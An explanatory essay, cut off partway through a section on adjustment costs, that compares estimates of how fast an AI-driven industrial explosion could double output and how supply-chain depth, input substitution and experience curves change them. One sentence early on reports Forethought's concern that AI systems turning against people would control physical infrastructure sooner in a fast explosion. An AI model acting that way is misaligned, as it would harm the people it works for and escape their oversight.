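# How models of an AI-driven industrial explosion account for supply-chain depth

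## What a doubling time measures and how supply chains enter a model

An industrial explosion is a period of accelerating growth in physical production that would begin once AI-run machines could build more machines without human labour. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, used the term alongside the older "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in what AI systems can do. At present, a firm that keeps buying machines soon runs short of people to work them. If machines did that work too, most output could go into building more machines, and growth would compound. Published estimates suggest that such an economy would double in about a year or a few years.

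These researchers care about speed mainly because it affects who holds power. In a fast explosion, Forethought argues, a country ahead in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and AI systems that turned against people would control physical infrastructure sooner. To quantify the military advantage, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a two-year head start means four times the production if production doubles every year, but only about 15% more if a doubling takes ten years.

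Any estimate of this kind has to account for the fact that machines are made by other machines. In the elbow of a humanoid robot, for example, an electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a gearbox called a reducer sits between the motor and the joint and trades speed for force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Elbows often use a cycloidal reducer, which replaces a long train of ordinary gears with very few moving parts but is notoriously hard to make.

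Cutting such a gear to shape takes a specialised grinding machine. Gear Technology's *NUM Helps Automate Production of Involute and Cyclodial Gears for Robotics* (2019) describes how Chien Wei, a Taiwanese machine-tool maker, set out in 2015 to build its own gear grinder, partly to shorten its lead times. Its first design, which relied on a general-purpose controller and separate measurements of the part, did not work for the cycloidal profile, so the company developed a new control system with a specialist supplier. A gear grinder also has its own supply chain. Thomasnet's *Gear Grinder includes on-board inspection* describes a large model with a stainless-steel base, cast-iron assemblies, twelve axes of movement and a measuring probe. Its spindles turn in precision bearings, bearing makers finish their rings on other grinding machines, and the steel comes from mills that use many gearboxes.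 The elbow's supply chain therefore leads back to more gears after a few steps.

### Which quantity doubles

A quantity that grows continuously at a rate *g* per year doubles in 0.693/*g* years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). Doubling takes about 1.2 years at a rate of 0.6 and about 23 years at 0.03, or 3%, which is roughly the growth rate of the world economy. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). A continuous rate of 0.6 compounds within the year, so the quantity grows by 82% in twelve months, not 60%.

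The arithmetic of a doubling time is the same whatever is growing, but researchers apply it to different quantities: the number of robots made per year, the number of robots in existence, all physical capital (equipment and structures), electricity output, or gross domestic product.

Yearly production and the existing stock already grow at different rates in today's robot industry. The International Federation of Robotics, IFR (2026), counted over 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025, 11% more than the year before, while the stock in use rose 9% to 5 million. If those rates held, installations would double in under seven years and the stock in about eight. The gap would be far wider in a boom. Suppose installations double every year from 600,000 and no robot wears out. The stock then goes from 5 million to 6.2 million, then 8.6 million, and passes 10 million only in the third year,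 so a headline about robots "doubling every year" would be true only of yearly output. Doubling times also differ by type of robot. Denain and Rivière find that production of humanoids is doubling every six months and production of robotic arms about every eight years.

Robots are also a tiny part of physical capital. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. At Forethought's round figure of $100,000 each, they cost $1.6 billion. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* puts fixed assets in the United States alone at about $50 trillion. Humanoid production could double several times without noticeably changing that total.

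Everything needs electricity, and Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single proxy for the size of the economy. Electricity output is also slow to grow, because power generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment. In the simulation in *Part 2*, machinery and primary metals double within months, while electricity takes years. Both figures come from the same model run, so a study that reports months and another that reports years may be measuring different outputs rather than disagreeing.

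GDP growth also depends on which prices are used to value output. An economy might make 100 machines and 100 haircuts, each selling for $1. Automation then multiplies the number of machines by ten and cuts their price to 10 cents, while haircuts stay the same. Output grows to 5.5 times its original value at the old prices, but less than doubles at the new ones. Statistical offices handle this by updating their price weights often, which works tolerably when prices change slowly and much less well when they collapse. For this reason, Binder does not try to convert physical output into GDP.

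Robots, steel and electricity all have the same doubling time only if the economy settles into balanced growth, with every industry expanding at the same rate. An estimate of that steady rate gives little information about the first few years, when the industries that make machines are still small and have to grow faster than the rest.

### Depth, diversity and capital

Economists divide a gear maker's purchases into intermediate inputs and capital. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's glossary entry *Intermediate inputs* describes the first as goods and services that go into producing other goods and services. The steel in a gear is an intermediate input, while the grinding machine is capital because it can be used again to make thousands more gears. The distinction matters for growth because a factory can buy steel as it goes along but must have the grinder before it starts.

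Capital intensity is the value of equipment and structures needed per unit of yearly output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a data-centre server costs about $425,000, including its share of building, power and cooling, and earns about $140,000 a year in rent, so its capital intensity is about 3. A sector with higher capital intensity takes longer to produce output worth as much as its own equipment and structures.

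Supply-chain depth is the number of production stages behind a finished good. Real chains branch and loop, so one cannot simply count the stages, but one can take an average. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, do so with a recursive rule:

depth of a good = 1 + the average depth of what its maker pays for, weighted by spending.

Payments to households, such as wages, count as depth zero. If a gear maker spends half its budget on wages and half on steel with a depth of 3, its gears have a depth of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Averaged across 40 countries, transport equipment has a depth of 3.63, metals 3.54 and machinery 3.37, compared with 2.29 for health and social work. These numbers look small for products with thousands of parts because a good share of the money leaves the chain as household income at every stage. They also exclude capital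 goods such as the grinding machine, because the underlying tables record capital purchases as a final use rather than an input, so the chain that matters for self-reproducing industry is longer than the one McNerney and colleagues measure.

Input diversity is the number of distinct goods that production needs across all stages. It is separate from depth, since a product can have a shallow chain with many inputs or a deep one with few. Average depth for a closed economy equals total sales (gross output) divided by GDP, so it stays the same when statisticians merge industries, but merging them hides the diversity of inputs. In the 35-industry data that McNerney and colleagues use, gears, bearings and grinding machines all belong to "machinery", so a shortage of one and a glut of another would cancel out. A model can therefore get depth about right and still miss most of the diversity.

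Depth can also be an advantage, because when each stage of a chain learns to use its inputs more efficiently, the savings accumulate on the way to the final good. McNerney and colleagues predict that prices should therefore fall faster in deep industries, and between 1995 and 2009 they did. Each extra step was associated with prices falling about 1.6 percentage points a year faster, though depth accounted for only 13% of the variation. This effect works through technical improvement, but Binder deliberately holds production methods fixed at today's, so a long chain can only add time in those estimates.

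### How easily one input replaces another

How much a shortage of one input reduces output depends on how easily producers can substitute other inputs for it. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

At an elasticity of zero, producers must use inputs in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input limits output. Denain and Rivière's reference humanoid needs six planetary reducers (the more common type of gearbox) and four cycloidal ones. With 600 planetary and 200 cycloidal reducers, a factory can build only 50 robots, leaving 300 planetary reducers it cannot use. When substitution is easy, a designer short of cycloidal reducers can use something else at slightly higher cost.

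Most growth models choose a value in between and put it into a CES function, a formula with one constant elasticity among all its inputs. For two inputs *x* and *y* of equal weight it reads

output = (½*x*^ρ + ½*y*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where σ is the elasticity. Start with one unit of each input, then multiply *x* by a hundred and leave *y* alone:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output, as a multiple of its starting level |
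|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the inputs are complements, so more of one adds little output without more of the other, and output has a ceiling. At an elasticity of 0.5, output never exceeds twice its starting level, even if *x* grows a millionfold. At 1 and above, there is no ceiling. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 changes the model's answer fifteenfold, even when all assumptions about robots and factories stay the same.

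### Three ways a long chain slows growth

The most obvious effect of a supply chain is that it adds capital that must be copied. Suppose a robot assembler has $1 of plant for each dollar of yearly sales. It spends 60 cents of each dollar on parts, whose makers have $1.50 of plant per dollar of sales. The parts makers spend half their revenue on steel, from mills with $2 of plant per dollar of sales. The total capital needed for each dollar of yearly robot sales is then 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2, or $2.50. If all output went into new capital with a similar supply chain, and nothing wore out, the system could grow at 1/2.5 = 0.4 a year and double in 1.7 years. Counting only the assembler's own plant would give a doubling time of about eight months.

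There is also a construction lag between spending resources on new capital and getting output from it, and this lag matters more when the economy grows faster. At 3% annual growth, tying up resources for six months means forgoing a gain of about 1.5%, while at a growth rate of 0.6 per year it means forgoing 35%. Lags add up along the chain wherever one stage has to wait for another, as when a reducer plant cannot open until its grinders arrive and the grinder maker must first expand its own works. Firms that see demand coming can avoid some of this delay by building at several stages at once.

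An input that cannot expand, or that expands much more slowly than the rest, becomes the binding constraint. If substitution is hard, investment in other inputs creates unused capacity. Strain-wave reducers, the compact type used in robot wrists, may be such an input. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* notes that a small group of firms makes them, with dedicated tooling, specialised measuring equipment and long qualification periods for new capacity.

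An argument that addresses one of these worries can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. In the comments under *Part 1* of Binder's series, a reader suggested that advanced chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital every year. The reply was that chips make up only a small fraction of the capital required, and that a larger chip sector can make up for long lead times. This addresses the cost of copying chip plants and, to some extent, delay, but it does not show that the chip industry can expand at the necessary rate, which was the reader's concern. The person replying did concede that one of the model's larger sectors might contain a bottleneck.

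Researchers have estimated the doubling time in four ways. Forethought uses simple ratios of what a factory or robot produces in a year to what it costs to build. Whole-economy growth models such as Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculate total output from a few aggregates, including a single stock of physical capital, and leave out intermediate inputs. Input-output models like Binder's start from official records of what each industry buys from every other, such as BEA's *Use table*, and compute the fastest steady growth that those input requirements allow. Denain and Rivière count parts and factories to estimate how many robots existing suppliers could support and how soon new plants could open.

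## Estimates from two simple ratios: Forethought's industrial explosion

In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar compare cost with yearly output for factories and for humanoid robots, and get about a year for each. They call the note rough. Almost all their assumptions about supply chains are contained in a few prices.

Davidson and Hadshar expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human workers. Through a phone's camera and microphone, an AI could watch each worker and give advice in real time. They guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Combined, these guesses give a gain of roughly ten times. The gain would come only once because the number of people to direct is limited. Robots would then replace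 the workers, and growth would start to compound. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures.

Both ratios apply to the moment when robots take over, with today's physical technology and as much AI labour as anyone wants. Rather than a single robot that copies itself, Davidson and Hadshar picture a set of factories that can reproduce as a group, "each producing parts for machines which produce parts for machines".

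### Factories that build factories

Take a factory that makes equipment for other factories. If it cost $1 billion and adds $1 billion of value a year, it can produce its own equivalent in a year. If it adds half as much, it needs two years. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. For US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought uses official figures to get

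doubling time ≈ capital ÷ yearly value added = $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years.

(The note prints this formula and the one for robots upside down, and gives the sums in billions, but its results follow from the correct versions.)

Two years is how long the existing factories would need to double the stock of manufacturing capital on their own. If new factories started producing as soon as they were paid for, the stock would grow at 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. If they took a year to build, the doubling time would be 2.0 years, so the simple ratio is about right in that case.

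Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure. The ratio leaves out the labour that goes into making capital, which is very roughly half the cost. They expect robots to be cheaper than workers, and think that running factories day and night more than makes up for what remains of that cost. Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by another factor of two to four. Their estimates for workers and firms multiply to six, but they consider that too aggressive because factories are hard to build quickly. Their final estimate is a doubling time of a year or less.

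The round-the-clock adjustment looks weaker further up the supply chain. A reader of Forethought's note pointed out that metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, as do most mines, and cited an AI model's estimate that makers of finished goods run about 100 of the week's 168 hours. Longer hours could raise those makers' output by at most a factor of 1.7, and they would then need 1.7 times as much steel from mills that have no spare hours.

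A larger omission is the capital of other industries. Value added excludes the ore, electricity and freight that manufacturers buy, so the $5.4 trillion does not include the mines, power stations and railways that supply them, which would also have to double. Suppose manufacturers contribute 70 cents of each dollar of new machinery, and their suppliers in mining, power and transport contribute 30 cents and need $5 of capital for each dollar of value they add in a year. The capital needed per dollar of machinery is then 0.7 × 2.1 + 0.3 × 5, or about $3, and the doubling time rises from two years to three.

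When a reader objected that robot factories need energy and raw materials, Davidson replied in the comments under Forethought's note that the calculation already covers them implicitly. Davidson suggested imagining the world's whole capital stock devoted to mining materials and building factories, and asking how long it would take to reproduce itself. This approach is sound and avoids counting any material twice, but it requires the capital of the whole supply chain, and the note's figure covers only manufacturing. The von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest steady growth an economy's production methods allow if it reinvests everything, includes upstream capital. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth* reports that Binder's version still gives roughly annual doubling, so the missing capital probably does not invalidate the estimate.

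Using the ratio also assumes that a dollar of capital can make anything. US manufacturing includes food, paper and medicines. For the sector to double its capital in two years, dairies and paper mills would have to make machine tools and transformers, or their owners would have to scrap them and build new plants. A shortage of one kind of machine barely changes the dollar total or the estimated doubling time.

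Finally, the calculation assumes that the economy reinvests all its output. In reply to a reader who found the estimates too slow, Davidson said that people consume about 80% of output today, and that each doubling would take five times as long if they continued to do so.

### Robots that pay for themselves

For the other calculation, Forethought imagines that humanoid robots drop from the sky tomorrow, able to do any physical task a person can. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot works three times the hours and, under good AI direction, gets twice as much done in each, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000,

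payback time = $100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

The price is a round figure from a range of $30,000 to $150,000. The payback time is six weeks at the low end of that range and seven and a half months at the high end. The number of robots is now the quantity that doubles.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. An economy that doubles every year has to build a new set of factories for that year's robots, so the factory part of the price rises tenfold. Building factories faster also costs more. A factory now takes one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling time would require new ones within weeks. (Denain and Rivière likewise conclude that robot output cannot rise much above its current trend until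 new factories open.) The two corrections lengthen the estimate to one to two years. Removing the cost of human thinking from the robot's price might then halve the estimate, again to about a year or less, though Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method than on the factory ratio.

The factory correction is where the supply chain enters, and a little algebra shows how much it matters. Let *T* be the doubling time in years and *f* the share of today's robot price that pays for factories and machines. In *T* years a robot does work worth $240,000 × *T*. A new robot, with the factory capacity behind it, costs $100,000 × (1 − *f* + 10*f*/*T*). Setting the two equal gives

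| Share of the price that pays for plant (*f*) | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 months |
| 5% | 8 months |
| 16% | 1 year |
| 40% | 17 months |
| 100% | 2 years |

Forethought does not estimate this share, but its range of one to two years corresponds to shares from 16% to 100%. The share must include every supplier's plant. A figure based only on an assembler's own accounts might be 5%, which would give an estimate of eight months.

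The formula still takes today's price as given, which assumes that every supplier can expand without charging more. Suppose reducers make up 15% of a robot's price and a shortage pushes their price up tenfold. The robot then costs $235,000 and needs about a year to pay for itself, even before the correction for new factories. Robots would still look like an excellent investment, but until someone builds more reducer plants, the number of robots can grow no faster than the supply of reducers. The payback time measures how much investors would like to expand, not how fast suppliers can.

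Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, had made much the same argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. Shulman started from a $50,000 industrial robot that works around the clock as well as a top factory worker. Its work is worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so it pays for itself within months. Shulman warned that financial and physical returns would diverge in such an economy, and tried to convert one to the other with the method Forethought later used. Factories that owners now write off over ten years would have to pay off in one, which raises capital costs tenfold. But Shulman expected mass production, better designs and the end of most wages to cut costs tenfold or more, enough to cancel the increase, and so estimated a doubling time of less than a year, falling to months. Forethought allows only a twofold saving at this step. Much of the gap between Shulman's "months"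 and Forethought's "about a year" comes from this guess about how cheap a robot can get, which neither estimate derives from the cost of parts.

For the first big wave of robots, Shulman proposed converting the car industry, as American factories converted to weapons in the Second World War. The industry makes over 60 million cars a year, which by weight would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. Weight is a crude measure, because a kilogram of finger joints is harder to make than a kilogram of door panels. Shulman acknowledged that robot hands are expensive and made only in very small runs, partly because the software to control them is lacking, but expected larger runs once AI supplied it.

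Rob Wiblin raised the supply-chain worry with Shulman in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Wiblin said that big, complex organisms reproduce more slowly than small ones, so an economy that needs so many different materials might take years to double. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed it to food and learning. Farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow far beyond the size of wild adults in six weeks, and people need years of education, whereas engineers can copy a trained AI in full. This is a reasonable explanation of why large animals reproduce slowly, but it doesn't address what happens to a factory that is short of only one material.

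Forethought's estimates for the first doublings of the robot population are not quite consistent. The main text gives "on the order of a year", while the appendix gives "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". Either would be faster than the latest doubling, which took six years. The appendix also cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, all of which have doubled about every two years. Those industries were small when they grew that fast, and could draw steel, glass and chips from much larger industries that hardly had to expand. If the whole economy were doubling, it would have no larger economy to draw inputs from.

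### Growth that speeds up

The estimates so far assume that technology doesn't improve, so the growth rate stays constant. Forethought then adds an experience curve, in which the cost of making a robot falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production doubles. If a robot takes half the resources to make, the same resources make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves.

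Trustworthy data for robots do not exist, so Davidson and Hadshar look at how many doublings of production it took to halve costs elsewhere. They find 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy, 1 to 10 for chemicals and 3 for the economy as a whole, and settle on 1 to 5 for robots. That range leaves out the upper half of the energy and chemical ranges, where costs fell more slowly. The figure of 3 comes from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who measured cumulative research spending rather than units produced, so it applies to robots only if robot research doubles whenever the robot population does. Davidson and Hadshar think this assumption is roughly reasonable.

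These curves imply very rapid acceleration. If the first doubling takes a year and costs halve every three doublings, the second takes 0.79 years and the third 0.63. At that rate, any number of doublings would take less than five years in total. Growth has to stop somewhere, and Forethought takes energy to be the limit. If 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth powered humanoids as efficient as the human body, which uses about 100 watts, there would be enough for 10¹⁴ of them. People have made fewer than 10⁵ so far, so production could grow by nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If costs halved every five doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to a few days over that growth. It would fall to a few hours if costs halved every three doublings, and to less than a second if they halved every doubling.

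Davidson and Hadshar do not use the calculation to forecast that a robot population will double in less than a second. They use it only to argue that experience curves could raise growth to the rates biology suggests are possible, such as those of fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. They caution that the extrapolation covers robots but not factories, machines and infrastructure. If one of those has a less favourable curve and no good alternative, it could hold back everything else.

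### When the slowest curve governs

The caveat turns out to change the answer a great deal, partly because humanoids are so new. Nine orders of magnitude of growth lie ahead of them only because people have built so few. Power stations and steel mills are already huge. Forethought itself sees room for world energy use to rise by only three or four orders of magnitude, and equipment for supplying energy has correspondingly less learning ahead of it. Starting from a doubling time of one year, and taking the more generous figure of four, the results are as follows:

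| Doublings of production to halve cost | Final doubling time after a billionfold expansion (humanoids) | Final doubling time after a 10,000-fold expansion (energy supply) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 53 minutes |
| 3 | 9 hours | 17 days |
| 5 | 6 days | 8 weeks |
| 10 | 6½ weeks | 5 months |

Davidson and Hadshar's middle case gives a few hours, but the figure rises to five months if energy equipment sets the rate and its costs fall as slowly as those of the slowest-improving energy technologies on their list. The choice of curve matters much less in the early years. A thousandfold expansion takes about two years if costs halve with every doubling, and seven and a half years if they halve with every ten doublings.

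The energy column is pessimistic in one way, because it treats energy equipment as the whole cost of expansion. If energy equipment is only a tenth of the cost at the start, the economy can shift resources into energy as everything else gets cheaper, and the five months could shrink to about two weeks. One reader complained that Forethought's note ignored Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that speeding up part of a process helps only until the rest takes up nearly all the time. By that rule, a small, slow-learning input does limited damage as long as more money buys more of it, but an input that money cannot expand in time is a much more serious problem.

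The same reader thought mines might be such an input. Going from exploration to a feasible project normally takes over a decade, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction and start-up 2.6. Davidson answered that the note sets aside human obstacles such as permits, and that a three-year build time for mines does not limit the economy to one doubling every three years. Robots could double every year while miners increased the number of mines eightfold in each three-year cycle. The arithmetic is right, but it requires seven mines under construction at any moment for each one in operation. Davidson thinks this is affordable because mines cost much less than other industrial capital. Construction would also have to start three years before the demand exists. In the first three years, before any new mine opens, an economy already doubling annually would have to get eight times the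 output from existing mines or do without the extra minerals.

Davidson argues more broadly that raw materials have never capped economic growth, because people find new deposits and substitutes, and that sceptics should explain why faster growth would be different. Another reader reasoned that, since the economy has grown by four or five orders of magnitude in the past 10,000 years, it would be surprising to hit a resource limit within the next tenfold expansion, but not particularly surprising within the next thousandfold. The experience-curve calculation extends much further, over a billionfold expansion.

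A solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, according to a review cited by a reader of Forethought's note. The reader took this as a minimum doubling time for solar-powered industry. Compounding lowers the minimum to between 0.7 and 2.8 years, but only if all the electricity goes to making panels, which leaves none for robots. Other readers replied that fusion or thin-film panels could allow much faster doubling, and that existing power stations could power the early growth. Still, this estimate covers only energy, one input that every factory needs, and it gives about the same doubling time as Forethought's ratios for the entire system.

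Some readers thought the estimates were too slow. One argued that a superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot and so follow a steeper curve. Davidson replied that learning ten times as much per robot would produce a one-off jump. AI would need only 10 billion robots to reach the doubling time that people would reach with 100 billion, and after that costs would fall along the same curve as before. But Davidson accepted that human learning might level off at a point where AI could keep learning.

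One reader objected to the comparison with fruit flies on supply-chain grounds. Most animals eat compounds that other organisms have already made, which the reader likened to a machine finding finished components lying on the ground. The reader put the energy required at about 1 megajoule per kilogram for an animal and 100 for industrial equipment, which starts from rock. Davidson pointed to duckweed, a floating plant that makes its own food and still doubles within days. The reader agreed that duckweed grows quickly (doubling in 1.3 to 4.5 days in one set of measurements) but noted that it takes its materials from air and water, where they need little purification. Because flies and duckweed have very short supply chains, their fast reproduction is weak evidence about an economy that has to mine and smelt.

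Davidson returned to the subject in January 2026 in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, an episode of Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast*. He and William MacAskill, also a researcher at Forethought, discussed the case for weekly doubling times and the limits that natural resources might set. One subscriber commented that tooling and supply chains had always been more of a bottleneck in manufacturing than design. Going from yearly to weekly doublings requires costs to fall about 52-fold. If costs halve every three doublings, as on the curve for the whole economy, that takes 140,000-fold growth, at least fourteen times the increase in energy use that Forethought thinks the Earth can support. To stay within that limit, either energy equipment would have to halve in cost at least once every 2.3 doublings, close to the best rate on Forethought's list, or industry would have to make far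 more from each unit of energy.

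## Whole-economy growth models: Epoch's GATE and the weak-link models

Forethought's ratios describe an economy that reinvests everything and in which robots already do all the work. Growth models relax both assumptions, since people in them choose how much to consume and the models can cover the period when machines are still replacing workers. These models leave out intermediate inputs, so any supply-chain limit has to be represented in another part of the model.

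### When machines do all the work

Suppose machines can do every job. The number of people no longer limits production, so twice as much capital makes twice as much output. Each year people save part of their output and turn it into new capital, while some of the old capital wears out. Then

growth rate = saving rate ÷ capital intensity − depreciation rate,

where capital intensity is that of the whole economy. Economists call this an AK model, after the formula output = *A* × *K*, with *K* for capital.

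*GATE* starts with $450 trillion of world capital and $110 trillion of yearly output, a capital intensity of 4.1. About 6.5% of the capital wears out each year. If people kept saving 27% of output, as they do now, growth would be almost zero, because the savings would only replace what wears out. If they saved everything, the economy would grow by 18% a year and double in about four years. Forethought's ratio for manufacturing implies a doubling time of two years, partly because factories need less capital per dollar of output than an economy that also includes houses and offices.

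Very fast growth therefore requires capital to become cheaper or produce more, as well as replace workers one for one. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumed in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) that computers keep getting cheaper while they take over people's jobs, and found that growth could rise tenfold or more. In a survey of such models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2020), Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek separate those in which machines replace workers only in making goods, where growth can settle at a higher rate, from those in which machines also do research, where growth can keep accelerating.

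In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later helped to build GATE, based their case for accelerating growth on the effects of scale. Doubling the workforce and its machines doubles output, and the larger economy also finds more new ideas, so output more than doubles. Human populations grow too slowly for this to have a dramatic effect, but AI workers can multiply as fast as people build computers.

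### From computing power to output

GATE leaves out new ideas except those that improve AI, so its growth comes almost entirely from multiplying labour. An imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, computing hardware, research on hardware and software, and all other capital. The planner knows how AI will develop and chooses each year's split to give people the most valuable consumption over time.

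Spending on hardware and research increases "effective compute", which is the number of calculations computers can do, adjusted for software efficiency. Better software improves every existing computer, while better chip designs improve only new ones. The planner uses some of this compute to train AI models and the rest to run them.

Training determines which tasks AI can do. By default, 10% of labour tasks are automated at the start, when the largest training run uses about 5 × 10^25 operations. The share begins to rise when effective training compute reaches about 10^30.6 operations, then rises by about 15 percentage points with every tenfold increase until AI can do all of them at 10^36.5. Running a model for longer on a hard task can make up for some missing training.

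The compute left over runs "digital workers". Their number on each task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. GATE adds them to the human workers on that task and combines all tasks with a CES function:

labour = (average over all tasks of *x*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65,

where *x* is the number of human and digital workers on a task. This value of ρ corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the tasks are complements. Epoch got it by roughly averaging the ends of a range, 0.45 to 0.87, from a review of published estimates by Knoblach and colleagues (2019). Those estimates measure how easily the economy as a whole replaces workers with capital, which is not quite the same as replacing one task with another.

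The last step combines labour with capital:

output = *A* × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35,

where *A* is constant. This formula has an elasticity of 1, so labour can make up for a shortage of capital without any ceiling. With ten times the labour, the existing capital produces 4.5 times as much. Capital intensity falls from 4.1 to 0.9, and the saving rate that gave no growth in the AK example now makes capital grow by 23% a year.

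For supply chains, this is probably the most generous assumption in GATE. It implies that with a hundred times the labour, the world's existing machines, mines and power stations would produce twenty times as much, even though many of them already run around the clock. Epoch also assumes that AI can replace people at every task without needing a body, though the launch post for *GATE* concedes that in practice AI will probably need equipment such as robots.

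GATE treats all capital other than computing hardware as a single stock, so gear grinders are interchangeable with houses. Its only default features that could represent supply-chain limits are the complementarity between tasks and the extra cost of expanding quickly. Users can add a fixed factor such as land or natural resources, but its elasticity of substitution is also 1. Even with this factor at its strongest setting, multiplying labour and capital by ten would multiply output by five.

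### If one task in twenty still needs people

Complementary tasks put a ceiling on output as long as some of them need people. Suppose the workforce is spread evenly over all tasks, and AI then does unlimited amounts of 95% of them while people still do the other 5%.

If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and workers cannot change jobs, output does not rise, because people do the same amount of the remaining tasks as before. If everyone moves to those tasks, each task gets 20 times as many workers and output can rise 20-fold.

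An elasticity of 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1, and the CES function becomes

labour = 1 ÷ (average of 1/*x*).

Unlimited tasks contribute nothing to the average. If workers stay where they are, *x* is 1 for the human tasks, so the average is 0.05 and the result is 20. If they move, *x* is 20, so the average is 0.05/20 and the result is 400. In general, when a share *h* of tasks stays human, the ceiling is (1/*h*)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay, and 1/*h* times as high if they move.

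| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling if workers stay | Ceiling if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 20× |
| 0.3 | 3.6× | 72× |
| 0.5 | 20× | 400× |
| 0.61 (GATE's default) | 100× | 2,000× |

Total output reaches these ceilings only after capital has grown in step with labour. A 400× ceiling leaves room for more than eight doublings, enough for an industrial explosion to transform the economy before human tasks stop it, while a 3.6× ceiling leaves room for fewer than two. The argument that a few human tasks must prevent explosive growth therefore holds only if the elasticity is low and workers cannot move.

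### How fast GATE's economy grows

In the runs Epoch described at launch, world growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% during automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), a follow-up for Epoch, reports that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth to pass 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks.

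Growth arrives early, even though tasks are complements, because the ceiling rises with each task AI takes over. The formulas above show how much. Suppose AI goes from being able to do 30% of tasks to 40%, supplies unlimited labour for all of them, and the capital stock stays the same. Output then rises by these amounts:

| Elasticity between tasks | If workers move | If workers stay |
|---|---|---|
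| 0.17 (lowest setting in GATE's range) | 13% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.61 (default) | 29% | 17% |
| 0.83 (highest setting) | 82% | 65% |

If AI takes a year to master those tasks, this is also that year's growth. With mobile workers, even the lowest elasticity allows 13% growth, because people who lose one job can do more of the remaining work. This helps to explain why Potlogea and Ho found that growth typically still accelerated greatly even with much stronger complementarity. GATE lets workers move freely by default.

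Epoch also built three optional add-ons that slow growth in the model. One reduces research spending, because AI developers capture only part of its benefits. Another makes investors unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and the third stops workers from changing tasks. With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated, and becomes explosive around full automation. But that run keeps the default elasticity. The table suggests that a low elasticity and immobile workers reduce growth far more together than either does alone. That combination also most closely resembles a shortage of specialised equipment.

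Potlogea and Ho do not believe the exact numbers either. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, over a hundred times the $200 billion used in GATE as the starting figure for actual spending on computing hardware. Adding investor uncertainty and the research add-on cuts initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level. They suggest that the world may be investing too little, but acknowledge that the model may be missing something that investors can see. In its guide, Epoch AI advises readers to use the model for broad patterns and warns that the solver sometimes fails to find the optimal plan.

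In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE's treatment of AI technology but thought its fixed elasticity was a significant limitation. AI might first help experienced workers by doing routine tasks, then replace or supervise them, which would change the degree of complementarity. Golub suspected that many of GATE's qualitative predictions could be fragile if the elasticity changed over time or differed greatly across the economy. Differences across the economy are especially relevant to supply chains, where some parts have ready substitutes and others have none.

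### The price of expanding quickly

Golub also called GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. Adjustment costs are the extra expense of adding capital quickly, and they are where Epoch explicitly brings in supply chains. For ordinary capital, *GATE* uses

spending = *i* + *a* × *i*²/2,

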